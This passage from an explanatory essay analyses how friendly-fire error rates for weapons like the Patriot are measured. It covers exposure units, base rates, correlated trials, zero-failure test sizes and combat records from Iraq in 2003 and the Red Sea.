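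Neither figure covers the Iraqi missiles that no Patriot engaged. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, as saying that an Army report documents 23 Iraqi missile launches, including one missile that exploded soon after launch. The Defense Science Board says crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were meant to defend. Not engaging the others was not necessarily a failure, since it is sensible to hold fire at a missile that will land in the desert, but a reader who saw only "nine of nine" would not know about those launches.

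The sortie count is precise, but it only approximates the number of flights exposed to Patriot fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) lists 41,404 sorties but excludes flights by special operations forces and Army helicopters, which a Patriot could also have hit. Human Rights Watch counts 20,733 fighter and bomber sorties in these data. The other half were flights by tankers, transports, surveillance planes and other aircraft, some of which may never have come near a battery. Both of the aircraft lost were in the fighter and bomber group, and dividing by that group's sorties alone gives one error in about 10,400.

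At the average risk of one in 20,500 per sortie, a pilot who flew 30 sorties in the war would have had about a one in 680 chance of a Patriot crew firing at the aircraft. The real risk must have varied greatly, because a Tornado crew returning to Kuwait had to fly past batteries that other crews could avoid.

The figure for hours assumes that all 60 fire units ran day and night for the whole 30 days, which cannot be right. The Arms Control Association notes that some Patriots moved forward into Iraq with American troops, and a battery does not search the sky while it is being moved. If the units were switched on only half the time, the rate doubles to one error in 10,800 hours. Whether to count the hours after the Tornado's loss when the radars were on but the launchers were on standby is also debatable, because a battery on standby could not fire but could be taken off standby with a single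 order.

Sources also disagree about the number of units. The Defense Science Board gives 60 in one place and "up to 40" American plus 22 allied ones in another. The Army lists 41 American and 13 allied batteries, for a total of 54, and the Los Angeles Times says about 50. Using 50 units instead of 60 changes the rate from one error in 21,600 hours to one in 18,000. The number of units affects the rate much less than the number of hours each battery was actually running.

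The number of observations is the weakest of the four. It is calculated as if every unit saw every sortie exactly once. According to the Army, the batteries stood in eight countries, so most of them cannot have seen most flights, but a battery near an airfield saw many jets twice, on the way out and back. The Defense Science Board says only that "possible" observations were in the millions. If an average of three units saw each sortie, there were 123,000 observations and the rate was one error in about 61,500, about 20 times the rate in the table.

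The numerator of the rate per observation is uncertain too. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. That makes three wrong classifications but one erroneous engagement. Including the Tornado, there would be at least four wrong classifications rather than two, which doubles the rate per observation.

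If the track came from interference, as in Hawley's account, the error began with an object that didn't exist and could have happened with no aircraft in view. The number of aircraft a battery observes would then be a poor measure of its opportunities for this error. Hours with several radars running close together might be a better one.

### The third incident

The Defense Science Board counts three fratricide incidents involving the Patriot, not two. In the third, on 24 March, a battery south of Najaf, Iraq, locked its radar on an American F-16. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board adds that the pilot believed the battery belonged to the enemy.

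The F-16 pilot attacked a friendly unit, so this erroneous engagement belongs in a reliability figure for the aircraft or its missile. The U.S. Air Force lists 408 missiles of that type fired in the war, which gives at least one known error in 408 shots.

Whether the Patriot also made an error depends on what it would have done next. The Los Angeles Times says the battery locked on "in preparation for firing a missile". StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, says the crew had left the battery on automatic while taking cover from Iraqi mortars, and that its software apparently recognized the F-16's identification signal. If so, the battery would probably not have fired. But StrategyPage is a weak source for this detail, and its wording is tentative.

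Either way, the battery launched nothing, so the incident does not belong in a count of its erroneous engagements. Adding it would give three errors in 12 engagements, or 25%, and one error per about 13,700 sorties.

Scorers could reasonably use a different failure event, such as locking on to a friendly aircraft, but they would then have to count every such lock-on. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that "more than a few" allied aircrews had to release radar-confusing chaff, manoeuvre hard and call for help to make a Patriot break its lock. Without a figure for those cases, nobody can calculate a rate of lock-ons. The F-16 case became famous because its pilot shot back, but that does not justify counting it and leaving out the others.

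### Why engineers count breakdowns per hour

Hours are the usual unit for equipment breakdowns. The Pentagon's testers assess Patriot ground equipment by its *mean time between critical mission failures*, which is the total operating time divided by the number of breakdowns serious enough to stop the mission. If ten batteries each run for 200 hours and have five such breakdowns in total, the mean time is 2,000 / 5 = 400 hours.

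This figure is useful for planning. If breakdowns are equally likely in every hour, the chance that a battery runs for *t* hours without one is

*R*(*t*) = *e*^(−*t*/*M*),

where *M* is the mean time between failures and *e* is about 2.718. With an *M* of 400 hours, a battery has an 84% chance of getting through three days.

Hours suit breakdowns because running the equipment helps to cause them. Electronics heat up, pumps wear and cables work loose whether or not anything is flying nearby. Another common measure, the *mission-capable rate*, is the share of time that a machine is fit for its job. The U.S. Air Force's list gives a rate of 87.3% for the F/A-18C during the war. A planner can use that rate to decide how many jets to send, but not to estimate how likely a Patriot is to shoot one down.

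Operating hours can be a poor exposure unit for misidentification, because a system can misidentify aircraft only when there are aircraft around. If an air defense battery ran for 1,000 hours under an empty sky without a breakdown, we would learn a good deal about its pumps but almost nothing about how it treats friendly jets. Hours work better where traffic hardly changes, such as at a base with the same flights every day, though the resulting figure would not carry over to a busier base.

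The Defense Science Board's summary shows how separate the two kinds of failure are. It reports that the Patriot battalions "operated reliably" in Iraq, and on the next page discusses the aircraft they shot down. Both statements can be true because the launchers worked when the system sent a fire command.

The same separation appears in later tests. In its report for fiscal year 2016, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, said that Patriot ground equipment had missed its reliability threshold in an earlier test and would have met it if the radar had broken down less often. It separately reported that new software for identifying friendly aircraft had faults and that operator training was inadequate for complex engagements. Fixing the radar would have raised the reliability figure to the threshold without correcting either problem.

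More reliable hardware could lead to more erroneous engagements. A radar that is out of order for a quarter of the time cannot misidentify anything during that quarter. If engineers repair it and change nothing else, the battery will probably fire at more friendly aircraft per month, although the rate of such errors per operating hour stays the same.

Reliable data on Patriot breakdowns are scarce, even though the Army first fielded the system in 1984. In its report for fiscal year 2017, DOT&E was still recommending that the Army collect reliability data from units in the field to calculate the mean time between critical mission failures. Records of misidentification are unlikely to be better, because near misses are much harder to notice than breakdowns.

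People who are used to mean times between failures may also misread a rate of misidentification per hour. In Iraq, 60 batteries made two erroneous engagements in 30 days, or one per 21,600 battery-hours. That rate can sound excellent because a single battery would run for almost two and a half years on average before making one, but 60 batteries running at once would make one every 15 days.

### Why a share of casualties is not an exposure rate

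The best-known figure about friendly fire is a share of combat deaths, not a rate per engagement, sortie, hour or detection. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, found that friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. Other counts give 146 deaths, which also works out to 24%.

The 148 deaths include those from both friendly and enemy fire, so the 24% share depends on how many Americans the Iraqis killed. It does not measure how often American weapons hit the wrong side, because the deaths are not opportunities for error. If the Iraqis had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3% of the total, even though American gunners would have made the same mistakes.

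The share of deaths attributed to friendly fire also rose because investigators reclassified deaths that had already occurred. The Los Angeles Times article *'Friendly Fire' Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reported that the Pentagon at first attributed 11 deaths to friendly fire, then raised the figure to 35 after investigators tested for chemical traces of American munitions. With the original count of 11, the share would have been about 7%. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that earlier wars had similar undercounts. Military writers often put the share at 2%, but it was at least 12% wherever its study found good data.

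The friendly-fire share also depends on which casualties people count. In 1991, friendly fire caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal American battle injuries, or 15%. When deaths are included, the share rises to 17% (Garamone, 1999, *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*).

For 2003, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) attribute 19 of 139 American deaths (14%) and 6 of 33 British deaths (18%) to friendly fire. Those totals include accidents. Without them, the American share is 17%, which may be where CNA (2018), a military research organization, gets its figure of 17% of US casualties. The British share rises to 43% of deaths from friendly fire and enemy action combined, because the enemy killed only eight British troops. The six British friendly-fire deaths presumably include the Tornado's two crew members, so a single erroneous engagement by an American battery caused a third of them.

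Friendly fire's share of combat deaths can mislead readers about a particular weapon. That share fell from 24% of American combat deaths in 1991 to 17% in 2003. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that no aircraft were lost to friendly fire in 1991. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003) puts the number of coalition sorties in that war at about 108,000. In 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,404 sorties. The rise in losses per sortie suggests that friendly pilots faced more danger in 2003, even though friendly fire's share of deaths had fallen.

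That second conclusion is also uncertain, because if the risk per sortie had been the same in both wars, chance alone would have put both losses in the second war about one time in 13. The zero for 1991 counts only aircraft lost. In February 1991, a Navy pilot reported that his own side had fired a surface-to-air missile at him, so the number of erroneous engagements may not have been zero.

Some officers prefer to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths. By that measure the 1991 figure is well under 1%, because American forces killed 20,000 or more Iraqis. This is slightly closer to a rate per engagement, since it compares mistaken attacks with intended ones. But a bomb that kills 50 soldiers in a bunker adds 50 to the denominator, although dropping it took only one decision.

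The Office of Technology Assessment defends using friendly fire's share of casualties to set priorities. It argues that in a war a country is sure to win, planners should try to keep losses low and deal with the causes in order of importance. If friendly fire causes a quarter of the deaths, it deserves a good deal of money and attention. That is a sensible use of the figure, but a buyer cannot use it to predict how often a new weapon will fire at the wrong target.

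A share of deaths also leaves out losses in which nobody dies. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentions estimates that friendly fire causes up to 20% of wartime casualties. The article is about three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, but all six aircrew survived, so the incident adds nothing to friendly fire's share of deaths.

Counts with no denominator are also common. The Federation of American Scientists cites an Army report that lists 55 Army fratricide incidents between September 2001 and March 2008, with the number rising from 2004 to 2007. Experts suggested that the pace of operations was partly to blame. If so, soldiers may have made no more mistakes per operation than before, but nobody can check this without the number of operations.

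## Why one system has different rates in different units

Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 made one error per 5.5 engagements, or one per 20,500 friendly sorties. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing the numbers of targets and non-targets the weapon encountered, which vary from war to war.

### From errors per hour to errors per engagement

Suppose the air-defence battery detects *N* non-targets per hour, mostly friendly jets and airliners, and *T* real targets. Let *f* be the chance that it engages a given non-target, and *s* the chance that it engages a given target. In an average hour it makes *N* × *f* erroneous engagements and *T* × *s* correct ones, so the erroneous share of its engagements is

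*N* × *f* / (*N* × *f* + *T* × *s*).

Suppose *N* is 200, *f* is 0.00001 (one in 100,000) and *s* is 0.9. The battery then makes 0.002 errors per hour, or one every 500 hours. The erroneous share depends on how often the enemy attacks.

| Real targets | Correct engagements per hour | Errors per hour | Erroneous share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.002 | 100% |
| One per 100 hours | 0.009 | 0.002 | 18% |
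| 50 per hour | 45 | 0.002 | 0.004% |

A friendly pilot faces the same risk in all three cases, but the error rate per engagement is about 4,000 times as high when one attacker arrives every 100 hours as when 50 arrive every hour.

Dividing errors by correct engagements separates the influence of the battle from that of the weapon:

errors per correct engagement = (*N* / *T*) × (*f* / *s*).

The first ratio, the number of non-targets per target, describes the airspace, and the second describes how well the battery tells them apart. An error rate per engagement combines the two, so a battery that is worse at telling them apart can have a lower error rate. Suppose one battery fires at one non-target in a million and guards a sector with one attacker per 100 hours. About 2.2% of its engagements are errors. Another fires at one non-target in 10,000 but faces 50 attackers per hour, so 0.04% of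 its engagements are errors. An official who compared these percentages would choose the second battery, even though it is 100 times as likely to fire at a passing friendly jet.

### How rare targets raise the share of errors

The *base rate* is the share of real targets among everything the sensors detect. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) applies the same formula to radar alarms. The chance that an alarm is real depends on the radar's detection and false-alarm rates and on how likely a target was to be there in the first place.

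Errors become a serious share of all alarms when the expected number of false alarms approaches the expected number of true ones. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows this for searches of a large population for a few suspects. For our battery, the two numbers are equal when there is one attacker every 450 hours. If attackers are rarer than that, most of the battery's engagements are errors.

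A test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets can therefore be very misleading. If *f* is one in 1,000 and *s* is 0.9, about 0.1% of the engagements in such a test will be errors. With 4,000 non-targets per target, 82% of the same battery's engagements would be errors. That ratio is realistic, since the Defense Science Board puts friendly objects in Iraq in 2003 at 4,000 for every enemy one. The Board considered the Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to those conditions, although it would be needed against heavy missile attacks.

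Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, calculated how an air-defence system should respond to a changing base rate. He imagined four sources of information with arbitrary performance figures: a transponder query, a sensor that recognizes aircraft without their cooperation, a visual observer and a tracking network. He assumed that 90% of unknown aircraft were friendly, assigned the highest cost to declaring a friend hostile, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost.

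That rule declares about 13% of enemies and 0.06% of friends hostile. Because there are nine friends for every enemy, about 4% of the aircraft it declares hostile are friends. If the share of friends rises to 99%, the figure becomes 32%, even though the rule and the sensors have not changed. Ralston suggests that this could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, when few enemy aircraft are left.

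The rule with the lowest expected loss in that situation is never to declare anything hostile. In his example, the sensor readings that most strongly indicate an enemy are 270 times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. Under his assumed losses, the system should declare an aircraft hostile only if that ratio is at least 81 when 90% of aircraft are friends, or at least 891 when 99% are. No combination of readings reaches 891. Better sensors or different losses would change this result, but a rule that makes sense early in a war can still become dangerous later even if the equipment has no fault.

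### Why the chance of error is not constant

*f* varies with operating conditions, although the conversion formula treats it as a fixed property of the battery. Jamming can block transponder replies, and clutter can distort a radar track. A crew handling ten tracks has less time for each, and an enemy can send missiles along the routes that friendly jets use.

Suppose *f* rises tenfold, to one in 10,000, when the battery faces 50 attackers an hour. The battery then makes an error every 50 hours instead of every 500. The share of its engagements that are errors also rises tenfold, but only to 0.04%, which is still about 400 times lower than the 18% in the quiet sector. The per-engagement rate would therefore make the battery look most reliable in the battle where it fired at friendly aircraft most often.

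There is some evidence that people's error rates depend on how many targets they expect. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed US Army experiments in which people searched infrared images for military vehicles. In one experiment, about 85% of the images contained exactly one target, and the observers learned to expect one. In part of that experiment, the researchers made the vehicle harder to recognize but left the background unchanged. Observers missed the altered vehicles more often and also marked more false targets. Presumably they expected a vehicle and, when they couldn't find it, marked something else.

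Silk concluded that the observers' state of mind affected the false-alarm rate much more than the amount of clutter did. He doubted that soldiers in combat would behave as the observers did in this experiment, because finding one enemy vehicle would probably make them expect more. If expectations matter at all, *f* depends on *T*, so an *f* measured in a quiet test cannot simply go into the formula for a busy battle.

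*Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, reports that in air-defence exercises, gunners who had just come under simulated air attack were more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Crews of the shortest-range weapons, who had the least time to decide, made identification errors most often.

Designers of software that recognizes military targets have to assume something about how common targets will be. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on such software, notes that it performs best when these assumptions match the test data, and recommends reporting them with the results. Software whose designers assumed a mass attack may fire too readily when there are few attackers.

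### Many looks at one aircraft

Testers usually calculate confidence bounds as if every trial were independent. Kerekes (2008) explicitly assumes both independence and a constant probability of detection for target-detection results. But repeated looks at one aircraft are rarely independent. If a jet's transponder is broken when the battery first queries it, it will still be broken ten seconds later. In video, the same rock can cause 30 false alarms per second, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*.

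Suppose testers collect *n* looks in total, with *m* looks at each object, and let *r* be the correlation between errors on two looks at the same object. When errors are rare, *r* is roughly the chance that one look is wrong if another look at the same object was wrong. If *r* is 0.5, the battery repeats about half of its mistakes on a second look.

If the looks were independent and the true error rate were *p*, the variance of the measured rate would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. The variance is the average squared distance between the measured and the true rate. But each look also tends to be wrong together with the *m* − 1 other looks at the same object, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The *n* looks therefore give only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective sample size*:

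*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0, every look counts in full. If *r* is 1, only one look per object counts.

The figure of 2.46 million observations for the Patriots in 2003 assumed that each of 60 fire units saw each of 41,000 sorties once, so *m* is 60. Nobody has published the real value of *r*. If it were 0.5, the effective number of observations would be 2.46 million / 30.5, or about 81,000. It would be about 357,000 if *r* were 0.1, and about 45,000 if *r* were 0.9. If there had been no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would have been one in 820,000 with all observations independent, but one in 27,000 with an effective sample of 81,000.

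*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that using the effective number in an ordinary bound is only a rough method, because the formula corrects the variance but not the whole distribution of possible results. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends the safer approach of counting independent objects, because people seldom know the correlation. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each source, are worth only about 48 independent ones at a correlation of 0.6. For the Patriots, the safer approach would be to count the 41,000 sorties, though even those are not fully independent if the same jet flies 30 times with the same faulty transponder.

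Testers should estimate *r* from non-targets only. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains why, using AI models that judge the same answers repeatedly. If analysts mix right and wrong answers, an accurate model seems to have highly correlated errors because it consistently accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Mixing missiles and airliners would inflate the battery's *r* in the same way.

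### Errors shared by every copy of the software

Counting separate aircraft does not help if the error comes from software that every battery uses. Suppose a new version misreads the radar return of a type of friendly jet that has not yet arrived in the region. The batteries could observe millions of other aircraft without the fault appearing. Once jets of that type arrive, every battery is likely to misread them.

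If any two trials can share an error, all *n* trials belong to one group, and the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between any two trials. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for repeated answers from an AI model. For any *r* above zero, the effective sample size never exceeds 1 / *r*, however large *n* becomes. With a correlation of only 0.001, a million trials count as fewer than 1,000 independent ones.

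Shared errors also change the risk to an air force even if the average rate stays the same. For example, 50 batteries might each fire at friendly aircraft by mistake once per 100 days on average, a rate of 1% per battery per day. If the errors are independent, the air force can expect one about every two days, and ten batteries will practically never err on the same day. If all the errors come from one shared fault, there may be none for 99 days, and then all 50 batteries fire at friendly aircraft on the same day.

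Separate crews can also make the same error, as the operators in Iraq did when they all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. The Defense Science Board says Patriot operators were trained to trust the software, and crews trained that way are unlikely to catch many of its mistakes.

Adding sensors is one remedy, but only if they fail for different reasons. Ralston added three more hypothetical sources to his original four. With the system set to declare half of all enemies hostile, the share of friends it declared hostile fell from about 1% to about 0.2%. He assumed that all seven were independent, but noted that information from a network might not be, because it may come from an earlier observation by a similar sensor. If a single program combines all seven readings, a fault in it could also spoil the result.

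With shared software, developers can correct a fault in every battery with one update, which is much faster than retraining 50 crews. But after the update, the old test record applies to an earlier version of the software, and the correction may have introduced a new fault.

### Improving the figure without improving the weapon

A developer can lower an error rate by adding easy cases to the denominator. Leaving an air-defence battery switched on overnight beside a closed airfield lowers the rate per hour, and doubling the hours this way halves it. Detecting airliners on scheduled routes at high altitude lowers the rate per detection, because the battery seldom mistakes them for missiles.

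The error rate per engagement falls if the developer adds easy targets to the test. Suppose a battery fires at two friendly aircraft and 90 correct targets, for an error rate of 2.2%. If the developer flies more slow, obvious target drones past the battery until it has engaged 900 of them, the rate falls to 0.2%, although the battery has fired at the same two friendly aircraft.

Large denominators can also mislead unintentionally. After the two shootdowns in 2003, an Army officer named Green compared them with more than 15,800 sorties flown over Iraq and spoke of "99.8 percent success", according to Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*. Two shootdowns in 15,800 sorties would give 99.99%. Both figures are calculated by counting every other flight as a success for the Patriot, including any that never came within its range.

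For image-recognition software, even the number of opportunities for error can be arbitrary. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers often calculate it by counting the target-sized tiles needed to cover the images, though this makes little sense for scenes with trees and sky. If half of a picture is sky, that half can add hundreds of opportunities to mistake sky for a tank. Testers can instead report false alarms per image, per square kilometre or per hour, but overlapping images may cover the same ground twice.

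Sometimes the numerator and denominator count different things. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a safety test of the AI model Claude 2 in which testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one harmful response. The correct rate is 1.2% of prompts. Dividing four by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is wrong because it divides a count of prompts by a count of responses. The rate per response can't be calculated from the published numbers because they don't include how many responses were harmful.

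Specialists have known about such problems since at least 2011, when Risko, Thompson and colleagues wrote in *Redefining automatic target recognition (ATR) performance standards* that the usual performance measures were inadequate for comparing algorithms. They said that the standard curve of detections against false alarms does not show how easy the classes were to tell apart.

The best protection is to set the mix of conditions before the test and report the results for each condition separately. In this invented example, a "difficult" pass is one by a low-flying friendly jet with a faulty transponder.

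| | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult passes | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors in difficult passes | 45 (0.5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Easy passes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors in easy passes | 0 | 0 |
| **Rate over all passes** | **0.45%** | **0.10%** |
| **Rate if 10% of passes are difficult** | **0.05%** | **0.10%** |

Battery B's error rate over all passes is less than a quarter of A's, but only because B's developer flew mostly easy passes. In difficult passes, B makes twice as many errors per pass as A. If officials require the same mix for both batteries, with 10% difficult passes, A has the lower error rate. Adding another 90,000 easy passes would then not change the rate for difficult passes or the weights in the last row.

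Reporting each condition separately leaves less data for each one. Battery A made no errors in 1,000 easy passes, but this is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.3%, which would be enough to reverse the ranking in the last row. Testers would need more easy passes with A before they could be confident that it was better overall.

It is also hard to define "difficult" without referring to the weapon's own results. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes this problem in attempts to measure how cluttered an image is. A background that confuses one algorithm may be easy for another, and no measure has been entirely successful. Officials can partly avoid the problem by defining conditions through things they control, such as altitude, transponder setting and jamming power. They can also include "confusers", non-targets that testers choose because they resemble targets, and report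 those results separately. But if the developer chooses the confusers, the software may already recognize them all.

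## Why peacetime gives few relevant trials

An air-defence battery can stand guard for years in peacetime without being in a situation where it might shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake, so a clean record from those years is weak evidence of what it would do in a war.

A *relevant trial* is an encounter that could have ended in the failure a claim is about. For a claim about erroneous engagements in automatic mode during a war, an encounter is relevant if the battery runs the same software in automatic mode, is free to fire, and operates in warlike conditions, such as jamming or a missile attack, when it meets a non-target that it could mistake for a target. The battery does not have to fire. If a friendly jet flies home through a missile attack and the battery does not fire at it, that is a relevant trial with a good result.

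Few peacetime hours contain such an encounter. Here is an invented record of 10,000 operating hours without an erroneous engagement.

| | Share of the row above | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Battery switched on | | 10,000 |
| In automatic mode | 5% | 500 |
| With an ambiguous aircraft in view | 10% | 50 |
| Under jamming or attack | 2% | 1 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 10,000 hours without an error. If every hour were relevant, the 95% upper bound would be one error per 3,300 hours. But only one hour is relevant, so the record only rules out rates above three errors per hour. If the launchers hold live missiles for only part of that hour, the relevant exposure is even shorter.

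The percentages are made up, but real crews' habits would have a similar effect. A sensible crew turns automatic mode off when friendly jets are nearby and nobody is attacking. This protects the pilots but removes the encounters that would show how automatic mode responds to friendly jets.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the battery has the same chance *p* of an error in every relevant trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no error in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who work at 95% confidence can rule out an error rate of *p* once this chance has fallen to 5%:

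(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3, and the bottom is about −*p* when *p* is small, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

This is the zero-failure rule. A single error raises the number of trials by more than half.

| To show an error rate below | Trials if there are no errors | Trials if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
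| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A good weapon can easily fail such a test. If the battery's true error rate is 1 in 3,000, three times better than the claimed 1 in 1,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000. Developers of sound weapons will therefore often see an error in testing and be tempted to argue that it should not count.

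*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes a method of comparing robot control programs that lets testers stop early, which cuts the number of trials by up to 32%. Even a 32% reduction would leave about 2,000 of the 3,000 trials.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random runs of a program with mathematical analysis of the paths through its code. This works best when failures are rare but concentrated in a few kinds of input, because random testing alone may need many thousands of runs to find a fault that affects one input in 10,000. It would probably be hard to apply to software that recognizes tanks with a large neural network, since such a network has few paths that anyone can analyse. Testers would still have to know how often each kind of input will occur in a war.

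Another approach is to take into account what assessors already believe about a weapon, for example because they trust its developers' methods. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate the most sceptical conclusion compatible with an assessor's starting beliefs. They write about self-driving cars, but their formula is general. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the battery's error rate is practically zero needs only about 750 error-free trials, by this formula, to become 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. One who starts out 50% confident needs about 2,900, almost as many as under the zero-failure rule.

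Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from the initial belief. Assessors of a car's braking software might base that belief on the long record of similar software on public roads. Nobody has a comparable record for weapons that choose their own targets in war, so an initial belief of 90% seems hard to justify.

### Fifteen months in the Red Sea

Trials accumulate much faster in war than in peace. From October 2023 to January 2025, US Navy ships defended themselves and merchant shipping against Houthi missiles and drones. Bryan Clark, a retired Navy officer at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Navy used more missiles for air defence in those 15 months than in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. His comparison is not an official count, but if it is right, the Navy fired at least 24 times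 as many per month as in the roughly 30 years before.

TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports official totals from Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, then head of the Navy's surface forces. By January 2025, ships had fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles and a combined 20 of the short-range ESSM and the SM-3, which intercepts ballistic missiles. They had also fired 160 rounds from their five-inch guns. The SM-3s were probably fired to defend Israel against Iranian missiles, so not all 220 missiles were used in the fight with the Houthis.

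The number of missiles fired differs from the number of engagements. McLane said ships fired about two rounds at each incoming missile, so 220 missiles would mean about 110 engagements. Crews can also engage a drone without a missile, by shooting it down with a gun or jamming it.

Even the Navy's counts of engagements are hard to compare. Fabey, in *US Central Command reports drop in ballistic missile launches and drone attacks*, gives 770 "total engagements" for one carrier group in a nine-month deployment. The group launched 155 Standard missiles, a family that includes the SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6, in that time. But TWZ reports only "more than 400" drones and missiles engaged by all Navy ships, aircraft and submarines in 15 months. The group's figure includes "non-kinetic" engagements, which would cover jamming, and may include attacks on targets ashore. For the same number of errors, dividing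 by 770 gives one-seventh the error rate that dividing by 110 does.

The clearest figure for a single ship is for the destroyer USS Carney. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, said it conducted 51 engagements in six months, more than any Navy ship had fought against an enemy since the Second World War, according to Yeni Şafak. If none of the 51 was an error, the 95% upper bound on the Carney's error rate is 5.7%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level, the Navy would need about 59 such deployments without an erroneous engagement.

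Even 5.7% is optimistic, because the engagements were not independent. On 19 October 2023 the Carney's crew shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in ten hours. If each shootdown counts as one engagement, more than a third of the deployment's total came from one fight, with the same crew, weather and software.

It is also unclear how many of these engagements were relevant trials of anything but a crew's judgement. The public totals do not separate engagements in which software made the decision from those in which a sailor did, or show how many friendly jets and airliners were nearby. At least two of the missiles went towards friendly aircraft, the two that the cruiser Gettysburg fired at American jets. Every jet that returned safely to its carrier during an attack was also a trial, but nobody has published the number of safe returns.

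### The disuse of Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot still has an automatic mode, but the US Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). In the remaining semi-automatic mode, the software recommends actions and an operator decides whether to fire.

Hawley recalls that when the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used that mode against Scuds in 1991 because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step, and its apparent success led commanders to trust it. After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, commanders barred crews from putting their launchers on fully automatic, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The Air Force, which controls when Patriots may fire, began to require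 permission for every shot, and Patriots did not fire again in that war.

These precautions were sensible, but they also ended relevant trials of automatic mode. A Patriot crew could now operate in semi-automatic mode for 20 years without producing a single such trial. The combat record of automatic mode consists of a few weeks in 1991 and 2003, with software that the Army has since replaced.

The Army may still need automatic mode again in a mass missile attack, which Hawley thinks could overwhelm human operators. It would then be using the mode in the most difficult conditions, relying on evidence more than 20 years old.

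It is unclear how Patriot crews manage without automatic mode. Hawley wrote in 2017 that intercepting ballistic missiles requires more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Newer software may give operators more help in semi-automatic mode, or the Congressional Research Service may be referring mainly to engagements with aircraft.

### Updates, test ranges and hidden enemy behaviour

A software update can make earlier trials irrelevant. Suppose an army's batteries together go through 600 relevant trials a year. If the software stays the same, the army can show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 after five years without an error. If developers change the identification software every six months, each version gets only 300 trials, and the army can never show an error rate below 1 in 100.

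Not every update has this effect. A new font on the operator's screen, for example, should not change which aircraft the battery fires at. But someone has to show that a change is harmless, which is difficult when the software is one large program or a retrained neural network.

Testers sometimes discard old data when a design changes. Boeing flew prototypes of the Air Force's T-7A, a training aircraft rather than a weapon, for hundreds of hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon's top test official said those hours could not count towards an assessment of the aircraft because the design had changed so much.

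Freezing the software to protect the test record would be a poor solution in wartime, because a captain under attack would rather have the corrected version than a long record for the faulty one. In the Red Sea, the Navy cut the time it needed to analyse a ship's data after a fight from about 40 days to about 48 hours. When the analysis revealed a software problem, specialists flew to the ship to make sure the right software was loaded. The general result, described in *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, is that the Pentagon can field new software faster than anyone can objectively assess it.

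Test ranges can't easily make up for the missing trials, because the encounters that matter most are difficult to arrange there. Range staff keep civilians and neutral ships away. They can remove the warhead and hire people to drive trucks past the munition's camera, but hired drivers follow a plan, whereas a family fleeing a battle may drive at high speed behind a column of tanks.

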